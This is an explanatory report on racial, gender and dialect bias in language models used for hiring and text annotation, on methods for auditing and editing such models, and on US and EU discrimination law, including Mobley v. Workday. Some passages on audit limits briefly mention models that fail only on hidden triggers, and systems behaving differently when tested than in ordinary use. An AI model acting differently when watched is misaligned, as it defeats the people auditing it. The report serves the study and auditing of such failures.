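*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports that newer models also gave worse ratings to African American English. Törnberg collected more than four million yes-or-no judgements from 19 models in early 2026. In one experiment, the models answered 39 questions about the people in 211 short biographies, with different names inserted. In another, they judged matching texts in the two dialects.

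| Judgement | Black name compared with white name | African American English compared with Standard American English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hireable | +3 points | −31 points |
| Self-disciplined | −6 points | −15 points |

All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable on average, but rated writers of African American English as less hireable when answering the same question. The penalty for dialect was about ten times the size of the advantage for names.

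Many of the other effects of names were tiny. For example, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the difference averaged 1.2 percentage points and was statistically significant for only one model. The models also probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The dialect effects are much larger, though they come from only 15 pairs of self-introductions and 20 pairs of messages. The largest is a 77-point drop in how often the models called a text professional. This drop partly reflects convention, since many employers expect standard English in formal writing, but convention doesn't explain why most of the models also judged the writers less intelligent.

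Names associated with minorities sometimes lead to worse results. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people, such as how to negotiate the price of a car. Names associated with Black women led to the least favourable advice. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports that systems that retrieve the résumés most similar to a job description favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%.

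### What could reconcile the findings

| Study | Models | Cue | Who did better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hofmann and colleagues | GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Dialect | Users of Standard American English |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B | Names | Women; in most models, white men over Black men |
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 2 and 3, Mistral Small | Names, colleges | Black candidates and women |
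| Arcuschin and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 | Names, pronouns, stated identity | Minorities and women |
| Törnberg, hireability | Eight OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and 11 from eight other developers | Names; dialect | Minority names; users of Standard American English |
| Tan and colleagues | 18, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B | Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | Chinese and Caucasian candidates |

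The type of cue matters, since Törnberg got opposite results from the same models when he used dialect instead of names. He suggests that developers have trained models against the bias that is easiest to notice. Anyone can compare the scores for a Lakisha and an Emily with the same résumé, and researchers have done so for decades. Bias against a dialect is harder to spot, so training may not have reduced it, while overcorrecting for names.

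This fits Hofmann and colleagues' finding about human feedback, and perhaps the penalties for less obvious cues in Singapore. The colleges are harder to explain, because an alumni network is an indirect cue but still helped Black candidates. However, Howard and Morehouse are so well known as Black institutions that naming them may indicate an applicant's race almost as clearly as stating it.

Overcorrection is still a hypothesis. Arcuschin and colleagues consider it too, but say they have no direct evidence for it. A good test would compare a model before and after the training meant to make it behave well, with everything else the same. Outsiders can't run this test on most commercial models.

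A model's bias also depends on the question it is asked. In Törnberg's experiment, Black names made people seem more hireable but less self-disciplined. If training has corrected the answers to one familiar question, there is no reason to expect the correction to carry over to related questions, or to advice about buying a car. The retrieval systems in the Brookings article rank documents by similarity rather than deciding whom to interview.

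Newer models might also behave differently from older ones, but this can't fully explain the conflicting results, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were tested both in the study that found a penalty for Black men in most models and in the one that found an advantage for Black candidates. The two studies' prompts differed in many ways, including the details about the employer.

Some of the disagreement may come from instability in the models' outputs. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that retrieval models could be as sensitive to edits unrelated to race or gender as to edits that signalled them. *Fragile preferences* reports that when GPT-4o-mini chose between a man and a woman, it picked the woman 54.8% of the time but the candidate in its preferred list position 92.8% of the time. Auditors need to swap the order of candidates, as Tan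 and colleagues did, and include edits unrelated to race or gender for comparison. But instability alone would push decisions in both directions, so it doesn't explain why all of Arcuschin and colleagues' gender effects favoured women.

The newest models named in these studies date from late 2025, so the results may not hold for models released in the second half of 2026. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) was published in October but used small open models from earlier generations. It reports an overall preference for female, older, popular and white-associated names in fill-in-the-blank sentences. But the paper lists different versions of two models in its methods and its results, and the preference for white-associated names didn't hold for every model.

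### Whether step-by-step reasoning reduces bias

Many newer models reason at length before they answer. This could make them fairer by letting them apply the principles they learned in training, or it could just make their justifications for biased answers more convincing.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tests models for implicit bias with a word-association task. The model receives a shuffled list of words, half about careers and half about family, and must write either "Ben" or "Julia" next to each. The score is the share of career words given to Ben, plus the share of family words given to Julia, minus 1. A perfectly stereotyped answer scores 1, and an even split scores 0. If Ben gets five of seven career words and Julia gets four of seven family words, the score is 5/7 + 4/7 − 1, or about 0.29.

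The researchers ran 15 such tests, covering race, gender, religion and health, 50 times each with and without reasoning.

| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning made a large difference for two developers' models and almost none for the others. The effect of reasoning is easier to isolate in the Claude result than in the OpenAI result, which compares two separate models that may differ in other ways.

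Apsel and Jones then repeated the test with words that have nothing to do with social groups. "Cause" is a neutral word, but people mostly use it about bad things, while "restore" tends to go with good ones. Reasoning didn't weaken these associations in any of the models, so it doesn't seem to suppress learned associations in general. More likely, some models apply what they learned about stereotypes in training when they reason. They may also just be better at recognising what the task is testing, in which case a lower score wouldn't mean fairer decisions.

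The evidence from actual decisions is mixed. When the prompt included Karvonen and Marks' details about Meta, asking three commercial models to reason first removed the racial gap. The gap returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who has tested a model with one prompt therefore can't assume that the result will hold if the wording changes.

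Tan and colleagues asked their 18 models for a two- or three-sentence explanation before each decision. The average gap between the most and least favoured groups rose slightly, from about 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points when the models chose between two candidates. Some models improved and others got worse, with no statistically significant pattern. Apsel and Jones switched on much longer reasoning, so the two results don't conflict.

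Training a model to reason at length doesn't necessarily make it disclose the hidden factors either. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which had this training, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a similar model that didn't. On loan applications, the search found the same number of unverbalized biases in both, though not the same ones.

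## What output tests miss and what inside access adds

Paired tests exposed biases that were missing from language models' explanations, but a test covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Kroll and colleagues therefore want organisations to build guarantees into a system before they use it. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), the legal scholar Pauline Kim replies that bias often comes from social processes outside the code, so such guarantees cannot replace checking how a system affects people.

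### Guarantees built into the design

Kroll and colleagues argue that output tests can't cover every input, and that comparing inputs with outputs "tells an analyst very little about why differential behavior was observed", a line Kim quotes.

Their alternative starts with procedural regularity, meaning that an organisation announced its rules in advance and applied them consistently. Cryptography can help prove this while keeping the rules secret. For example, a bank could publish a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint of its model, before it takes applications. Nobody can work out the model from the fingerprint, but a changed model would no longer match it. The bank could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show a rejected applicant that the committed model produced the decision, without revealing the model. Kroll and colleagues say that such techniques can also show that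 a model ignores a particular attribute, such as race.

Bank B could pass both checks. It applies one rule to everyone and doesn't use race, yet it approves 45% of majority applicants and 30% of minority applicants. Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good policy, and that the tools for preventing discrimination are less robust than those for proving consistency.

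Kim thinks better tools would not close this gap. Kroll and colleagues discuss a design rule, from Dwork and colleagues, that requires a system to give similar people similar chances. Suppose everyone agrees that leadership matters for a job, but managers underrate women's leadership. A man and a woman who lead equally well then get different ratings, so a system that compares people by those ratings can obey the rule and still treat the two differently. Someone could detect the problem only by looking at the actual outcomes.

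Kim also concedes that an audit alone can't identify exactly when and how discrimination occurs, and that designing a system to be fair from the start is by far the better practice. Kroll and colleagues want design tools partly so that reviewers will have good evidence later. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether to audit than about how much an audit can achieve, including whether *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court case about promotions, prevents an employer from correcting a model afterwards.

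### Hiring at random as a cure

Suppose a model trained on biased records wrongly rates women as weak candidates. An employer that follows these ratings will hire few women and never find out that the ratings are wrong. Kroll and colleagues suggest hiring some low-scoring candidates at random and updating the model with data on their performance.

Kim objects that this won't work if the measure of performance is biased too. Say that 60% of female applicants would do the job well, but the model predicts 30%. The employer hires 100 women at random, and 60 do well. The model will learn the right figure if supervisors rate everyone fairly, but if they recognise only half of the women who do well, 30 women get good ratings and the model's prediction looks right. Hiring 1,000 women would only make the employer more confident in the wrong figure.

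The objection is correct for this kind of bias but not for every kind. If the ratings are fair and the problem is that recruiters never gave women a chance, random hiring fixes it. In Cowgill's theory of recruitment, only random choice removes this distortion completely. Li and colleagues' exploring model, which deliberately gave chances to applicants unlike those in the records, also found more people whom the firm wanted to hire. An employer needs to know where the bias comes from before relying on this remedy.

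The strength of Kim's practical objections depends on the job. Supervisors must not know whom the employer hired at random, which is hard to arrange. The cost also rises steeply when few applicants are suitable. To have an 80% chance of detecting that women's true success rate is 60% rather than 30%, an employer needs about 20 random hires. To detect that it is 2% rather than 1%, the employer needs about 1,000, of whom 980 would fail. Interviewing some people at random instead of hiring them is much cheaper, but then the interviewers' judgement becomes the label.

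Kim's argument also counts against audits that calculate error rates from supervisors' ratings, because those audits inherit the supervisors' bias.

### Groups, cues and causes

A system can look unbiased if the auditor checks one attribute at a time. Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from younger women, younger men, older women and older men. It approves 80% of the younger women and older men but only 40% of the younger men and older women. The approval rate is then 60% for each sex and 60% for each age group, so both impact ratios are 1. But the ratio between older women and younger women is 0.5.

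Checking every combination of traits soon becomes impractical. Two sexes, seven racial categories, three age bands and disability status make 84 groups. With 10,000 applicants, the groups would average 119 people each, and the smallest would have far fewer.

An output test can also miss bias tied to cues it doesn't vary. An auditor who varied only the names in Törnberg's experiment would have found a small advantage for Black applicants and missed the much larger penalty for dialect. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds that ordinary test sets often miss rare failures, such as those that occur only when the input contains a particular trigger.

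Even when a test finds a gap, it may not show what to repair. A résumé-screening service might combine a language model with a filter that discards some applications first. An auditor who sees only the final answers can't tell which part caused the gap. The audited party may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

### Audits that expire

An audit measures a model as it is on the day of the test. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask which later changes to the model would not change the result. In their theory, the owner gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and says what type of model may replace it, for example a neural network in place of a simple weighted score. The auditor then looks for models of the new type that have the same gap in selection rates, within a tolerance ε. An earlier method by Yan and Zhang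 required the new model to give the same answers on a set of test cases, which left the owner little room to change the model.

The number of decisions the auditor needs is at least proportional to

d / ε²,

where d is what Ajarra and Basu call the SP dimension (SP stands for statistical parity, or equal selection rates). It measures how many different ways of treating the two groups the new type of model can produce. Halving the tolerance therefore quadruples the minimum sample. If the new type of model is so flexible that it can fit any pattern of decisions on arbitrarily large sets of cases, no sample is large enough.

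The guarantee covers only the size of the gap, so an update that turned a 10-point advantage for men into a 10-point advantage for women would count as no change. The experiments were also small. With 1,000 decisions, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points on criminal-justice records and 0.8 points on school records, both above the intended tolerance of 0.5 points.

The method also relies on the owner to announce the change. A bank that runs its own credit model can do that, but a company that rents a language model over the internet may not know that anything has changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested such models three times over 13 months, with 248,400 queries in total. Each model read a pitch for a start-up and decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied.

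Facchini first tested four models in September 2025. A year later, their developers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name. In 2025, it offered graduates of elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other graduates. In 2026, the difference was €12,966, although the prompts were identical. The model also no longer favored French names over white American ones.

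This is moderately good evidence that the model's overall pattern of bias had changed. A joint test of nine effects was statistically significant, but none of the nine was significant by itself once Facchini allowed for multiple tests and the small number of names. It is also unclear how much the results vary anyway. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the education effect in GPT-4.1 was almost the same, but in that time the effect in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had risen from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, a bigger change than GPT-4.1's in a year.

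The successors to the four models also favoured elite graduates, but by different amounts.

| Developer | Advantage for elite graduates, older model | Advantage for elite graduates, successor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 |

These averages count a refusal to invest as zero. After correction for multiple comparisons, only DeepSeek's change was statistically significant, and it shows how an old audit can mislead. The older DeepSeek model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than others and, when it did, gave them €30,435 more. The newer model funded them 33 percentage points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. Someone who rechecked only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by about two-thirds.

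Facchini chose an elite education because its effect was large enough to track. It isn't a protected attribute, and she doesn't say that favouring it is unfair. Women also had an advantage in all 16 tests that used the original pitch, though its size varied widely.

Developers give customers little warning of changes. In the contracts Facchini examined, the stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and none guaranteed a stable model. In the two cases where she could compare stated notice with actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months instead of six. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for one version of Gemini to a newer one but kept the old name available. New York City, by contrast, accepts an audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

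Facchini recommends that every response carry a record of the model version, and that a change of model trigger a new audit. Both seem sensible, and a commitment of the kind Kroll and colleagues describe could make the record harder to fake. She also recommends auditing whole classes of models, because the bias she tracked persisted when individual models changed. Auditing by class is riskier for racial bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each, and one model favoured both white-sounding names and men. An audit of the whole class could easily miss that model. Its results also show that the preference for Black and female candidates found by Karvonen and Marks isn't universal.

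### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. The last column of the table applies them to bias.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Answers to inputs the auditor chooses | Outcome comparisons and paired tests |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer | More information from each query |
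| White-box | The weights and internal calculations, and permission to retrain the model | Searching for proxies and testing repairs |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Tracing a bias to a choice of data or label |

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access, mainly because it gives evidence about the system people will actually use. A model depends on both its training data and its training method, so an auditor who has studied only one of these can't say how the finished model behaves. Black-box tests also protect trade secrets, cost less, and still work when the developer switches to a different kind of model. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and white-box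 access to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component.

Casper and colleagues argue that output tests are not enough. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the choice of inputs affects the conclusion. A model may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased. They also point out that companies have an interest in limiting auditors' access to a system's internals. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

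The two positions are closer than the titles make them sound. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not always sufficient and can't reveal developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues agree that querying a system is useful.

Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues partly because they are addressing different questions. Cen and Alur assume someone has already decided what to test, such as whether selection rates differ by more than five percentage points. For that question, a large enough set of outputs is usually the best evidence, and reading the weights adds little. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to find and explain failures nobody has specified, and outputs are much weaker evidence for that.

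They also disagree about how much access auditors should have by default. Cen and Alur see confidentiality and cost as reasons to grant further access selectively, and doubt that auditors can tailor their methods to every developer's system. Casper and colleagues think developers can limit leaks by letting auditors run tests on the weights without copying them, or by having auditors work in secure rooms under legal obligations. If they are right, confidentiality is a weak reason to refuse access, though the audits would still need time and expertise.

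Cen and Alur's framework offers a way to handle a company's refusal to give inside access. Suppose the law tolerates a gap of five points in selection rates, and an auditor who could test only 100 people from each group finds a gap of two. With selection rates near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the auditor can't tell whether the true gap is above or below five. The company passes if the law presumes compliance, but if the law presumes non-compliance, it fails until it provides better evidence, which gives it a reason to open the system up.

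### Searching a model for proxies

Datta and colleagues show what an auditor can do with the inside of a model. Their method finds proxy use, as they define it, and repairs it. It works as follows:

1. List every part of the model, such as each question and branch in a decision tree.
2. Measure each part's association with the protected attribute and its influence on decisions.
3. Flag the parts that exceed both thresholds, and ask a person which of them are unacceptable.
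4. For an unacceptable part, try replacing it, or something close to it, with a constant. Keep the replacement that costs the least accuracy while bringing the part below a threshold.
5. Repeat until no unacceptable parts remain.

Datta and colleagues tried this on a decision tree that predicted income from the Adult data without using gender. The search flagged the tree's first question, about family relationship. The possible answers included "husband" and "wife", so the answer revealed most people's gender. The repair kept this question and most of the tree, but replaced a later question about education with a constant. This made the first question much less influential and weakened the link between gender and the tree's predictions.

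The search can also find associations inside a model that are stronger than the one in its final decisions. In data on 118 firefighters from the *Ricci* case, the whole promotion rule had an association with race of 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the parts for lieutenants and captains had 0.051 and 0.060. All three are small (district and race at Bank B scored 0.16), so whether they matter depends heavily on the threshold.

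Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements for proxy use, which is a theoretical reason to look inside the model. Suppose every street in a town has residents of only one race. One program infers an applicant's race from their street, checks that it matches the race of the street's residents, and approves the applicant if it does. The two always match, so the program approves everyone. Another program approves all applicants without using any information about them. The two programs have identical outputs, but only the first infers race.

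The example also shows a weakness of the method, which would flag the first program even though it harms nobody. The result depends on how the program is written, and Datta and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could exploit this. The search also needs data on the protected attribute, and it can miss many weak proxies that matter only in combination. Yeom and colleagues' version for linear models covers some of these cases. It allows any fraction of each weighted feature, so it can't list the combinations one by one and treats the search as an optimisation problem instead. Neither method extends easily to a language model, which has no short list of meaningful parts.

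### Editing a language model's representations

Karvonen and Marks approached the hiring biases they had found through the language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every word or part of a word in a text. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction along which the two sets of activations differ. They did the same for texts about men and women.

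They then changed each activation v while the model was working. For one direction u, with length 1, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u is the activation's position along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about white people average 3 along the race direction and texts about Black people average 1, the edit moves every activation to 2. The rest of the activation stays the same.

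The researchers found the directions using short invented scenarios that openly indicated race and gender, then tested the edit on real résumés. It reduced the gaps in interview rates for the four open models from as much as 11% to typically below 1% and always below 2.5%. It also reduced the advantage for applicants linked to historically Black colleges, although the scenarios did not use colleges as a cue. This suggests that the colleges affected decisions largely through the model's representation of race, and not only through prestige or location. The paired test could not distinguish between these explanations.

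The edit had little effect on general ability in two models and a larger effect in the others. The table gives their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

A cruder edit, which moved activations to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. In settings where the models already showed little bias, the midpoint edit changed the overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8%.

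The results come from one study, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Karvonen and Marks cite a less successful attempt by Nguyen and Tan, who used a different method to erase racial information from two smaller models. It removed about half of the bias and worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested ways to switch the gender encoded in a representation. Shifting the group averages made a gender classifier predict the intended gender in over 99% of cases for all three models. A more complex method only slightly reduced the remaining gender gap in predictions of people's professions, for example from 0.109 to 0.105. This supports the idea that simple edits can be quite effective, but the paper didn't test hiring decisions.

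Karvonen and Marks tested only for bias between Black and white candidates and between men and women. They didn't test dialect, where other studies found bias against Black applicants, so an employer would still need paired tests to find out whether the edit works for dialect. Most employers couldn't make the edit anyway. As *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes, it requires the model's weights, and customers of closed models such as Claude and Gemini have few options beyond changing the prompt or removing personal details from the résumé.

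## How the law treats proxies and statistical evidence

An audit can show that a hiring model selects far fewer women than men, but it can't show that the employer has broken the law. In the United States, that depends partly on which doctrine the plaintiff relies on. A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate, so it suits cases where a model has learned a proxy that nobody chose. The Trump administration is trying to narrow disparate impact in employment law and has removed it from the main federal rule on lending.

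### Griggs and the three-step test

Disparate impact law began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers more often, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. It held that Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

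A gap in outcomes is not enough to win. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite people and the other jobs mostly to white people. The Court told them to identify the specific practice responsible. Congress changed other parts of that decision in 1991 but kept this requirement. A claim that reaches trial now has three steps, as described in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion:

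1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The company whose model selected by district accepted far fewer people from group B than from group A, although the groups were equally qualified. The model is the practice a plaintiff would challenge, and its impact ratio of 0.11 is far below the four-fifths threshold. Switching the district reverses every decision, which shows that district causes the gap. The company would then have to show that district is related to doing the job well, but its model only predicts whom past managers hired. Even if the company could show this, choosing at random would give it equally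 good employees and no gap. A real plaintiff wouldn't know that the groups were equally qualified, and would need the company's records to prove it.

### When using a proxy is disparate treatment

An accurate generalisation about a group is no defence to a claim of disparate treatment. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), a city department made its female employees pay more into its pension fund than men because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court ruled this unlawful even though the statistic was correct. A hiring model that received applicants' sex and lowered women's scores would be hard to defend for the same reason, even if its predictions were accurate.

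When an employer uses a proxy, its reason for doing so matters. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before he qualified for a pension based on ten years' service. The Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension is not in itself age discrimination, because length of service and age are distinct, though correlated. But it left open a claim against an employer that targets people close to a pension because it assumes they are old. An employer that adds district to a model to keep out a racial minority is in a similar position.

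The law is less clear when an employer merely knows about a proxy. Suppose an auditor tells the company that using district shuts out group B, and the company keeps using it because the model predicts its managers' choices well. In a 1979 case about hiring preferences for military veterans, nearly all of whom were men, the Supreme Court distinguished between acting because of an effect and acting in spite of it. Under that distinction, knowing about the effect is not the same as intending it, but knowledge can still be evidence of intent, especially if the company rejects an alternative that costs nothing and works just as well.

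### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

European Union law makes a similar distinction. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. An apparently neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

The closest European case to Bank B's penalty on the East is *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. It said people in the district tampered with meters. The EU's Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted or kept the practice for reasons related to ethnic origin. Otherwise it would be indirect discrimination, and the company would have to show that no less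 harmful measure would work. The complainant, a shopkeeper, was not Roma, but she could still bring the claim because the practice affected everyone in the district.

A bank whose model learned to penalize one district would probably face a claim of indirect discrimination, unless someone could show an ethnic reason for the penalty. To defend against that claim, the bank would have to prove that the penalty was necessary, which is harder than proving that it improved predictions.

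### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American case about AI in hiring. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that screening tools can infer race from details such as college and postcode. His résumé lists Morehouse College, one of the historically Black colleges that affected language models' choices in Karvonen and Marks' experiments.

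In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley's disparate impact claims about race, age and disability go ahead in July 2024. Workday had argued that the law didn't cover a software vendor. Lin answered that it covers employers' agents, and that employers can't escape liability by handing their hiring to someone else. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate.

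At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding that the software is biased. Mobley had no data on other applicants. Lin inferred a possible disparity from his complete lack of success with many employers and from his allegations about biased training data.

That inference is enough to start a case, but it is weak statistical evidence. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that, according to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of an offer, about one person in 2,600 would get 100 rejections in a row. But if the jobs Mobley wanted made offers to only 2% of applicants,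 about one in eight would get that many. One person's applications also share the same résumé, so they aren't independent.

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to join the age claim as a group. She found that Mobley had adequately alleged a "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the standard for this approval is low. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

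Another plaintiff in the case, a cancer survivor with asthma, raised the issue of proxies for disability. In March 2026, Lin dismissed her disability claim because the complaint didn't explain how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities, but allowed her to revise it, as HR Dive reported. The revised version alleges that hiring tools can use "proxy indicators" of illness, such as medical leave or gaps in employment. Lin let this claim proceed on 22 June 2026.

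In that ruling, Lin decided only that the plaintiffs had permission to add a theory about proxies, which Workday had disputed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, describe this as a ruling on the scope of her earlier permission. It didn't settle whether an employment gap is legally a proxy for disability. An employment gap counts as one under some definitions of a proxy but not others. In the same order, Lin held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its California headquarters.

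Workday denies the claims. It told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). If true, this is a good answer to a claim that the software uses race or age directly, but a weaker answer to a disparate impact claim, since the model that selected by district was never given anyone's group either. An unbroken work history may also look like a qualification, but selecting for it can exclude people who have been ill. Workday also says it tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups, and those test results would be more relevant evidence.

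The plaintiffs asked Lin in September 2026 to let them sue on behalf of much larger groups. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that:

- the case concerns three features, built by two companies on different data, which each customer switches on and configures for itself;
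- there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000 people at all;
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that the parties exchanged do not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

The missing age data could be a serious problem for the plaintiffs. Workday also argues that plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument is less convincing, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, whatever software the employer used. A useful comparison would need the records of all applicants, including those who got jobs. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

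### Does the existing law fit algorithms?

Pauline Kim, who defended output audits against Kroll and colleagues, called disparate impact law "a poor fit" for hiring by algorithm in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017). One problem is the second step, where the employer must show that a practice is job-related. Employers use a model because its features predict something they want. If a correlation with that outcome is enough, nearly every model will pass, including one that predicts biased ratings. Barocas and Selbst raised a similar worry. Others point out that trade secrets can prevent applicants from learning how a system works.

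Yunsieg Kim and Eisler take the opposite view in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, a 2026 essay in the *Stanford Law Review*. They argue that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than the human managers it was designed for. They contrast algorithms with the managers in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion. Thousands of managers had made those decisions at their own discretion, so the women could not point to one common way of deciding. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, which makes it easier to identify as the practice at fault.

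Kleinberg and colleagues also noted that an expert can rerun an algorithm on altered applications. Such experiments also help at the third step, because the plaintiff can train an alternative model and measure its effects. Kim and Eisler add that at the first step the plaintiff needs to show only what a model does, not how it works. A company that can't explain its own model may struggle to justify it at the second step.

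Kim and Eisler blame the small number of successful cases on a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm assessed them, and they can't see how it treated anyone else. A rare exception was iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected applicants because of their age. It settled with the EEOC for $365,000 in 2023. Kim and Eisler want the law to let testers submit fictitious applications, give regulators a right to aggregate results, and require companies to report outcomes by group. They model the last proposal on the yearly count of workers by race and sex that the EEOC voted to abolish in December 2026.

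Software is easier to test than a manager, as they say, but many real systems aren't the single fixed process they describe. Workday's customers configure the features differently, and a language model may rate applicants differently after a change to the employer's prompt or an update to the model. Removing a feature correlated with race, one of the alternatives they suggest, often fails because other features carry the same information. Choosing a more suitable label can work much better, as it did for the hospital software, though the patients selected with the new label accounted for less of the hospital's spending. An employer could point to a similar trade-off to argue that an alternative isn't equally effective.

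Better access to data also wouldn't resolve Pauline Kim's objection. Data can prove that a gap exists, but a court still has to decide whether predicting a manager's ratings counts as predicting good work. The two sides are closer on the third step. Kim and Eisler cite *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), which Pauline Kim co-wrote, for the point that many different models can be about equally accurate, so a less harmful one will often exist.

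### Changing a model after an audit

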